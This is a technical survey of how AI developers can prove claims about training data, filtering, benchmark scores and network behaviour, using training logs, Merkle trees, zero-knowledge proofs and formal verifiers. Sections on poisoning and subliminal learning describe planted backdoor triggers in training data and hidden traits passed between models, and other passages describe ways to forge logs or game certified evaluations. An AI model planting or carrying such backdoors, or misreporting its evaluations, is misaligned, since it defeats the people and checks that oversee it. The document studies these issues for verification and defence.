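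For a model with 2 billion weights and an edit to 42 of them, the chance of detection is about 0.01 × 42 ÷ 2,000,000,000, or two in ten billion. The theorem has to allow for this case, so its guarantee against all possible false steps is very weak. In experiments on a 100-million-parameter model, however, edits designed to avoid the sketch still showed up in it whenever they meaningfully changed the model's outputs, apparently because computer arithmetic is not exact. This is useful evidence, but a better search might find an edit that changes the outputs without showing up in the sketch.

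The theorem also assumes that the developer gets only one attempt. Otherwise, the developer could abandon the record and start again whenever the program chose a false step for replay. The verifier therefore issues a new random number for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

### The program that keeps the record

The recording program runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer could interfere with it. For the formal proof, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Their fast version replaces the cryptographic proof with an obfuscated virtual machine, a program scrambled so that its owner can't easily read or alter it. They assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. Someone who extracted the signing keys could produce a valid record of a training run that never happened.

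The overhead of 1.19 times is for the obfuscated version, and nobody has yet shown such a low overhead with the full cryptographic guarantee. The obfuscated version also runs in the same Python interpreter as the developer's training code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against tampering there as "best-effort".

In a test, an AI agent running Kimi K3 was given the software and asked to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. No full professional security audit was commissioned, and a company or state with a strong motive could spend far longer trying. Running the recorder inside an attested chip might be safer, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip and its maker.

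### Why finished weights cannot prove exclusion

All of these methods need a record from the time of training. Without one, a developer cannot in general use the finished weights to prove that, say, a particular novel was not in the training data, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

Different training data can produce the same weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w that it outputs as its prediction, and its error is the square of the difference between w and the correct answer. The average gradient is 2(w − 4) both for a batch with the answers 3 and 5 and for a batch with the answers 4 and 4. Training on either batch therefore changes w by the same amount, however many times the developer repeats it, so the final value of w cannot show whether the data contained a 3.

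For large models, a counting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the code, random seed and starting weights are fixed. At two bytes per token, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up 30 terabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model are 140 gigabytes. There are vastly more possible datasets than possible weight files, which means that many datasets must lead to the same weights. But nearly all possible datasets are gibberish, so this doesn't show that a developer could find a believable alternative to the real one.

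In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) edited the log of a real training run to make a believable alternative that hid a chosen example. They replaced every batch containing that example with a batch of other examples that had nearly the same gradient, which they found by searching random batches. The edited log appears to show that the model never saw the hidden example, although the weights are unchanged. They call datasets that can replace each other in this way forgeable.

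They were concerned with unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a model after a request under privacy law. They concluded that the developer can prove this only by showing that it followed a suitable procedure, since the resulting weights can't prove it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the same technique to a developer accused of training on someone's data, who could answer with a forged log that leaves the data out.

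Forging a log is harder than these results suggest. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest repetitions of a training step differ because of rounding. The errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a tight threshold would reject the existing forgeries. Perfect forgeries may exist in theory, but the forger must find one made of valid examples, such as images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that this is computationally infeasible even for some simple models. A carefully checked log can therefore be good evidence that the developer left particular data out of training, but that evidence comes from the log, not the weights.

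Membership inference, the usual way to look for traces of training data in a finished model, estimates whether a particular example was in the training set. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on, so a surprisingly small error suggests that the example was included. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should judge these tests by how many training examples they find while wrongly flagging no more than about one in a thousand of the others. Most earlier tests did poorly by this standard. The paper's own test was ten times as powerful, but it still gives only statistical evidence.

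*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often flag examples that only resemble something in the training data. For example, a model might do well on one newspaper's report of an election because it trained on another newspaper's.

To use a membership inference test in court, an accuser would have to show how often it flags data that the model wasn't trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out that this usually requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the disputed data, which the accuser can't find out without training another model.

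The paper describes an exception for people who prepare in advance. Suppose a writer generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in a web page before any developer collects the page. If a model never trained on the page, the hidden string has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one on which the model makes the smallest error, so that is the chance of a false accusation. Watermarked data can work in a similar way, and so can getting the model to reproduce a long passage of the disputed text.

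Even these methods can show only that a model trained on something, not that it didn't. If the hidden string gets an ordinary score, the model may never have trained on it, or may have trained on it once and kept no detectable trace. A developer who might need to prove that it excluded certain data has to start keeping a record before training begins.

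## What an approved dataset does and does not show about its contents

If a regulator examines a dataset, approves it and publishes its fingerprint, a developer who keeps the right records could later show that a model was trained on that dataset and nothing else. How useful this is depends on what the regulator could establish about hundreds of millions of documents before approving them.

### Proving that a document is in the set, or is not

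With a single hash of the whole dataset, anyone who wanted to check one document would need all the others as well. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The regulator approves the root. Here is a tree for four documents, with the hashes shortened to two digits and H standing for the hash function:

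```
               root = H(P, Q)
              /              \
      P = H(12, 35)      Q = H(58, 91)
       /       \          /       \
      12       35        58       91
```

To prove that the document with hash 35 is in the set, the developer hands over the document, the hash 12 and the hash Q. The verifier hashes the document to get 35, calculates H(12, 35) to get P, then calculates H(P, Q) and compares the result with the approved root. A document from outside the set would pass only if the developer had found two inputs with the same hash. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. For a dataset of 410 million documents, that is 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

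To prove that a document is absent, the developer needs a tree with its bottom row in numerical order, like this one. Suppose a novelist asks about a book whose hash is 47. The developer proves that 35 and 58 are in the tree, and the paths to them show that they are the second and third entries. If 47 were in the tree, it would be between them, but they are adjacent, so 47 is absent.

The regulator has to check the sorting, because a developer could otherwise put 47 out of order, after 91, and still give the same proof. In the auditing scheme from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the developer publishes the whole sorted list of commitments, so anyone can check the order. At 32 bytes per commitment, the list for 410 million documents would take up about 13 gigabytes.

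### One changed character

These proofs apply only to exact files. If the dataset contains the novelist's book with one extra space at the end, that copy has an unrelated hash, and the proof that the original is absent remains valid. Hashing short passages, as Liu and Sharma do, makes such copies easier to detect, since the rest of the book still matches. But a paraphrase or translation may have no passage in common with the original.

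A regulator who approves a dataset might therefore mean any of three things:

- This file was, or was not, in the approved dataset.
- A named classifier, meaning a program that scores documents for some kind of content, gave every file a score below a stated threshold.
- Nothing in the dataset teaches anyone how to make a weapon.

A Merkle tree can prove the claim about files. A developer can also prove classifier scores, because they are the result of a calculation. But nobody has an exact definition of text that teaches someone to make a weapon, so in practice developers have to use a classifier instead, and the claim about weapons is only as reliable as that classifier.

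### Proving a classifier's scores

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes a protocol for legal disclosure, where one side must hand over every document of a certain kind. The holder first publishes hashes of its documents. The other side then sends a classifier, and the holder runs it on every document and gives a zero-knowledge proof of each result. The paper suggests that the same protocol could show that a dataset contains no copyrighted material. The developer must publish the hashes before receiving the classifier, because it could otherwise reword documents until they passed.

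Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested a similar method on 1,020 photographs of flowers. For each photograph, they proved that the features a neural network extracted from it were unlike those of a copyright holder's image. The proofs cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph. At that price, proofs for 410 million documents would cost about $43 million. This estimate is very rough because text needs a different classifier and many documents are long.

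A regulator who is allowed to see the data can run the classifier and doesn't need these proofs. In a 2025 study with a dataset of about that size, filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100s.

### What filtering can do

That study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), is good evidence that controlling a dataset's contents changes what a model learns. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, they used a harmless proxy, a public set of papers and test questions on related subjects.

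They used a language model to draw up a list of 6,178 technical terms from these papers. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.4 per cent of the main training set. A weaker version used a classifier to decide whether to remove some of these documents. The classifier read long documents in pieces and rejected a document if any piece scored above 0.0105. This threshold removed about 5 per cent of the data for the last stage of training, but there is no reason to think that documents become dangerous at that score.

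In one test, the list of terms caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The language model that generated the list also produced some of the test's labels, so the 98 per cent partly measures the consistency between the model's list and its own labels.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filter lowered accuracy from 36 to 24 per cent, about what guessing would give. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 43 to 35 per cent. The average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell only slightly, from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent.

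The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000. They could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt contained it, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit. An approved dataset is therefore weaker evidence about what a product with web search can do than about what the model can do alone.

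### Replies to *Deep Ignorance*

Two 2026 papers support the finding that filtering makes models less knowledgeable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The paper acknowledges that its classifier finds text about a dangerous subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model more capable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to do worse on such text. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone.

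The ignorance may not last. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins but about as well on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and even the largest model needed only about $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the text would be the main obstacle, since the proxy papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

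Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. A model can have many versions with different weights but identical outputs, and some learn faster than others during fine-tuning. With very little computation, they converted the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model into a faster-learning version, which then learned its fine-tuning examples about as well as the unfiltered model did. They conclude that the original result may reflect how the weights were represented more than it reflects the missing data.

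That conclusion may be too strong. On questions outside the fine-tuning examples, the converted model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered model scored 60 per cent. The filter may therefore have had some lasting effect, but three runs of each model are too few to be sure. The test also lasted only 293 steps.

Their mathematical result is harder to dispute. They construct a simple model that contains no information about the removed data, yet learns the unwanted task in one step of fine-tuning. So a proof that certain documents were absent from the training data can't guarantee, without further assumptions, that a model will be slow to learn their contents.

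### A few hundred bad documents

Nobody can read 410 million documents, and a few bad ones can make a difference even in a very large dataset. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

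Making a model produce gibberish is a fairly harmless goal, and more complicated behaviour might take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. But so few poisoned documents are very hard to find by inspecting the data. If 250 of 410 million documents are poisoned, a regulator would have to read about 4.9 million at random to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and would then have to recognise it.

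Filters can also miss poisoned documents. If a filter catches 98 per cent of them, an attacker who plants 12,500, only 0.003 per cent of the dataset, can expect 250 to get through. A filter for weapons-related text might catch none, because a poisoned document need not mention weapons.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied backdoors in models that act as agents on a user's computer. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents in a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts that contained the trigger, but it survived all the later training on clean data. They conclude that a filter would need to catch nearly every poisoned document, and that developers should treat the origin of their training text as a security question.

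Once someone has identified a poisoned document, a Merkle tree lets any developer with an approved root prove whether an exact copy was in its dataset.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Anyone who screens data with a classifier also assumes that what a model learns from a document is related to the document's meaning. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception they called subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that Cloud's group told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. The group then fine-tuned a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on those numbers. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

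Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. They told the teacher to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model rejected any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and small or unclear for three other animals. The dolphin effect was still 18 points when the sentences were insults about dolphins.

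Skills and conditional behaviours can pass this way, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27 to 44 per cent, and to 60 per cent with a different training setup. In another experiment, they trained the teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names.

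Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the test used a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from the one in training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight of its new tasks and presents a way to detect and prevent it. But those experiments and the ones in *Beyond Owls* used low-rank fine-tuning, so they don't test whether the effect depends on it.

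The effect is also most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this to traces in the teacher's text that are specific to that model. So there is little evidence that a model trained from scratch on web pages would pick up hidden traits this way. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text written by another version of the same model, a common way to use synthetic data.

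### When a model wrote the data

As a control for the letter-counting experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a second student on a different model's answers to the same 11,000 prompts. This model had no extra training in counting, and the student's accuracy stayed at 27 per cent. The two datasets differed only in which model wrote the answers. A classifier that detects text about counting would pass both, because the researchers had removed all such text.

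For synthetic data, a regulator therefore needs to know which model generated it. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the generating model for unwanted traits. A developer could store the hash of that model's weights beside each document in the Merkle tree. Akgül and colleagues propose something similar for sources and licences, and *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that training data came from an approved source without revealing the data.

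The tree shows only that nobody has changed a label since the regulator approved the root. The proof is still valid if the developer entered the wrong model. To check a label, a verifier could run the named model again on a sample of the prompts, or ask for an attestation from the server that generated the text. The first check requires the developer to have kept the prompts and random seeds, and the second requires the developer to have used chips that support attestation. Neither works for text that an unknown model wrote and somebody posted on the web.

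Even if a dataset's label correctly names the model that wrote the data, that model may have learned from another model's text. If model C trained on text from model B, and B on text from model A, a regulator worried about hidden traits needs records for all three. If A's developer kept none, the regulator can only test how A behaves.

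## Proving a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs

A developer can prove that a model scored 92 per cent on a particular test of 1,000 questions while keeping the weights secret. This is the easiest claim to prove about a model's behaviour, because the test is a finite list and the proof doesn't have to cover any other questions. The model answers each question, a grading program compares the answers with a key, and the score is the share that match. A zero-knowledge proof can certify this computation in much the same way as it certifies a training step.

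### From separate answers to a certified score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prove a model's outputs on ordinary benchmarks. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and runs the model on every question. For each answer, the developer produces a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that weights with the published hash give that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proof without contacting the developer again.

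The developer can publish all the answers with their proofs and let others compute the score. Or it can keep the answers private and publish a single proof that the other proofs are valid and the score is correct. Outsiders learn more from the full answers. For example, they could discover that a face-recognition system works much better on white and male faces, which they couldn't tell from its overall accuracy alone. But a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy of the model.

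A customer also needs to know that the provider is serving the tested model. South and colleagues propose letting a customer who doubts an answer challenge the provider to prove that it came from weights with the same hash as the tested model's. The provider can return answers immediately and later produce proofs only for those that customers challenge.

In 2024, proving a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs worked only for tiny models. The largest language model in one paper's tests had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took 46 minutes.

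In the same year, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested a more general scheme, ZkAudit, which they also used for the flower photographs. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. An auditor can then send any program that takes the weights and data as input, and the developer runs it and proves the result. One audit checked whether a film-recommendation model was ranking an item suspiciously low. At 90 per cent confidence, estimating the item's rank to within five percentage points took 600 random samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The scheme hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture.

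### The cost of proving inference

The earlier figure of nearly 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters comes from zkLLM, a 2024 system. The zkLLM paper reports that proving one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Xia and colleagues timed a later version of the code on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated that all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes.

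Newer systems are much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole replies from small models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which proves that a response came from a model the provider has committed to. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai. The start-up Attestable has also published figures.

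A test of 1,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each has a million tokens. The table gives a rough estimate of how long each system would take to prove a model's outputs on this test using one machine. The speeds come from inputs of different lengths and from different hardware.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Time for a million tokens | Who reported the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
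| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 | 4.5 days | Its developers, in a 2024 conference paper |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Processors only | 1.4 | 8 days | Its developers, mostly at the company Lagrange Labs |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 6.3 hours | MoonMath.ai |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 | 53 | 5.2 hours | Attestable's blog |
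| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16 of its 401 billion parameters for each token | One H100 | 111 | 2.5 hours | Anthropic |

Most of these figures come from the companies that built the systems, and some are easier to check than others. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve themselves and got 57 tokens per minute in a setting where its developers had reported 64. MoonMath.ai has published Sable's code, and Anthropic has open-sourced FlashProve (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Attestable's figures are the hardest to assess. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company called them "alpha results", did not name its proof system, and as of August 2026 had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the measurements.

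Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so the million-token test would cost about $16. If the model reasons at length and uses 16,384 tokens per question, Sable needs 398 seconds for each question. The whole test would then take 4.6 days on one GPU and cost about $275, which is affordable for a developer releasing a large model.

Sable is not suitable for secret weights, however, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a proof of this kind would leak the weights after about 20,000 uses, or 20 tests of 1,000 questions. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the one the model scores highest. This is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. For longer answers, FlashProve can check every token, but by a looser standard.

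Proving is still far slower than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server takes to process the same prompt. A developer might accept this delay for a test run once before release, but probably not for every customer's request. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for occasional audits and trusted hardware or sampling for high-volume services.

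The software can also be faulty. The zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues adapted did not tie the claim to the values of the weights, so a proof still passed if someone changed only the weights. Code with this flaw cannot certify a score. FlashProve's protocol has a security proof in Lean, but the programs that implement it have only been tested.

### What the specification has to fix

The claim "This model scored 92 per cent on this test" leaves out many details that can change the score. The specification must include the exact sequence of tokens that the model receives, including any hidden instructions, and the program that turns text into tokens. Otherwise, a developer could add hints to the prompt. The specification must also include a rule for when an answer ends. Solberg points out that if a provider cut a reply short, FlashProve would accept it as a valid shorter reply.

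If the model chooses tokens at random, the developer must not be able to choose the random seed. Suppose that a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. About one seed in 50 would give it a score of at least 92 per cent on 1,000 questions. The developer could run the test with 100 seeds, which takes little compute without proofs, and then prove only the best result. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from a random number that the client supplies. The developer could also try many prompt formats and prove only the best result, so the parties should agree on the format before the test.

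#### Number formats

These proofs apply to a model converted at least partly to whole-number arithmetic, while most providers serve the floating-point original. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Test scores differed much less. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems. If the gap were similar on another test and the whole-number version had a certified score of 92 per cent, the original could score anywhere from about 90 to 94. A developer can remove this uncertainty by serving the whole-number version.

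Song proposes proofs about the floating-point model that the provider serves. The prover checks a random sample of the computation and allows for rounding errors. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. This kind of proof could catch a provider that serves a much cheaper model, but it is too loose to certify a test score, because changing one token can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

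#### The grader

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because the program only has to compare one token with the answer key. To grade a programming test, the program has to run the code the model wrote. South and colleagues note that proving the result without revealing the code would also require a proof of that run.

Many tests use another language model to grade written answers. The developer then has to prove the grader's computation too, and the specification has to fix the grader's weights, prompt, seed and number format, along with the information the grader receives about each answer. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found in a pilot study that model graders changed some of their scores when the grading was no longer blind. Even with all of this fixed, the proof shows only that the grader gave these scores, and they may be wrong. An error in an ordinary answer key causes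 the same problem.

#### Who chose the questions, and when

A developer who can choose the questions after seeing the model's answers can get almost any score. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, the developer can drop 131 of the 200 it got wrong and truthfully prove a score of 92 per cent on the remaining 869. An examiner can prevent this by publishing a hash of the full test in advance. The developer should then commit to the weights before it sees the questions, because it could otherwise train the model on them.

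The developer eventually has to see the questions to run the model and produce the proofs, so the examiner can't safely reuse them for the developer's next model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) avoids this problem with hardware that encrypts its memory, so that the developer can't read the test and the examiner can't read the weights. In its first live use, the system tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private set of safety questions. Both sides have to trust the hardware, as with other forms of attestation, and the protection can be expensive. In a prototype from *Attestable Audits* (2025), running a benchmark in a protected environment cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary inference on CPUs and 21.7 times as much as on GPUs.

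A developer could also keep a test private, publish its hash, and prove that its new model does better on the test than its old one. But South and colleagues point out that such a score means nothing on its own to people who know nothing about the questions, and they write more generally that a certified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

A good score also does not show that a large model produced it. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that make the computation equivalent to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid, and the model with those weights does achieve the score. This does not harm a customer who cares only about the score, but it would mislead a regulator who wanted evidence of the model's size.

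### What a clean test implies about other inputs

A proof of a model's answers to 1,000 questions covers only those questions. Estimating how the model would do on other questions requires a random sample. If an examiner draws the 1,000 questions at random from a larger collection and the model gets 92 per cent of them right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its score on the whole collection is about 90 to 94 per cent. That interval is not guaranteed to hold if the developer chose the questions.

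For safety, people often want to know how rarely a model fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly drawn prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula gave the earlier limit of one failure in a thousand from 3,000 clean prompts. With n = 10,000, the chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so 10,000 clean prompts lower the limit to about three failures in 10,000. At that rate, a billion queries drawn the same way would still produce about 300,000 failures.

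A stricter limit needs a proportionally larger test. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, the examiner would need about three billion prompts with no failures. At 6.4 cents each, proving the results would cost about $190 million. The proof only rules out lying about the results, so it wouldn't make the statistical limit tighter.

The limit also applies only to prompts from the same source as the sample. If the examiner sampled English questions from office workers, the result is weak evidence about requests in Thai or about long sessions in which the model writes software. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker's prompts, because an attacker doesn't choose them at random.

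Testing every prompt is impossible even if the prompts are much shorter than the 1,000 tokens in the earlier example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, ten-token prompts. Most of these are gibberish, but a claim about every input has to cover them, and an attacker can type gibberish.

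## Proving what a network does on every input in a range

A verifier can sometimes prove a claim about every input in a range by working out what the network does to the whole range at once, instead of trying each input. The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. In a prototype, its designers replaced a table of more than two gigabytes, which gave the right manoeuvre for each situation, with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out that tests can't rule out a bad answer somewhere between the situations tested.

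Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five instructions, which are "clear of conflict" (no need to turn) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The instruction with the lowest score wins. One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an aircraft coming almost straight at the drone. It applies when:

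- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the other aircraft is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead
- its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, so that it is flying almost directly towards the drone
- the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

In all such situations, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The Reluplex solver proved this for all 42 networks it was meant to cover, in a total of just under eight hours. It proved another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

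The solver also found a situation where one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another 35 networks violated the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

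### Two units by hand

The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Two units are enough to show how verification works:

```
a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
y = a + b
```

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The quickest method is to compute an interval for each value in the network from the intervals of its inputs. Since x is between −1 and 1, a and b are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for the fact that a and b can't both be large.

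An exact method splits the problem into cases. Each unit is either active, passing its total on unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0.

| Unit a | Unit b | Possible values of x | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest possible value of y is 1, so the claim is true. Within each case the network is a linear formula, and standard software can find its maximum quickly even with thousands of variables. But each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so two units give four cases and 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

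Reluplex avoids most of these cases. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables whose values may be temporarily inconsistent, then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repeated corrections fail. Often it had to split only about a tenth of the units. For the property about oncoming aircraft, the solver needed an average of 1,240 splits per network.

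Newer verifiers often avoid splitting by bounding each unit's output between straight lines that depend on x, rather than within a fixed interval. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when the two lines are added, leaving 1, so y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. This proof doesn't need separate cases. In a larger network the lines are usually too loose, so the verifier splits a unit or the input range, recalculates the lines for each half, and repeats.

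Proof time depends on the size of the range as well as the size of the network. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to a given input could change the network's advice. For one input, proving that they could not took six seconds when each number in the input could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when the limit was 0.1.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that violates a property of this kind is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm can quickly solve every case of such a problem.

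The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, it calculates

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If all three parts of the clause are false, the inner sum is 0, and the result is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If any part is true, the inner sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0, and the result is 1. The network does this for every clause and adds the results. For a puzzle with 50 clauses, the total reaches 50 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the total always stays below 50 could therefore quickly solve the puzzle. The full proof adds a few more units to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

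A violation is easy to demonstrate by running the network on the input that causes it. Proving that no such input exists may be much harder. If NP and co-NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof. In that case, the chip that Tegmark and Omohundro imagine could never run some safe networks, however much computing power the developer had to search for a proof.

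### What verifiers can do now

Researchers compare verification tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). ACAS Xu properties, some of which originally took days to check, now have a time limit of just under two minutes each.

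Many of the problems concern local robustness. For example, a tool has to prove that changing every pixel of a photograph by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range can't change the label a network gives it. Such a proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the original. It also doesn't show that the label is right.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,082. This was roughly 95 per cent of the track, going by the sizes of the same problem sets in 2026.

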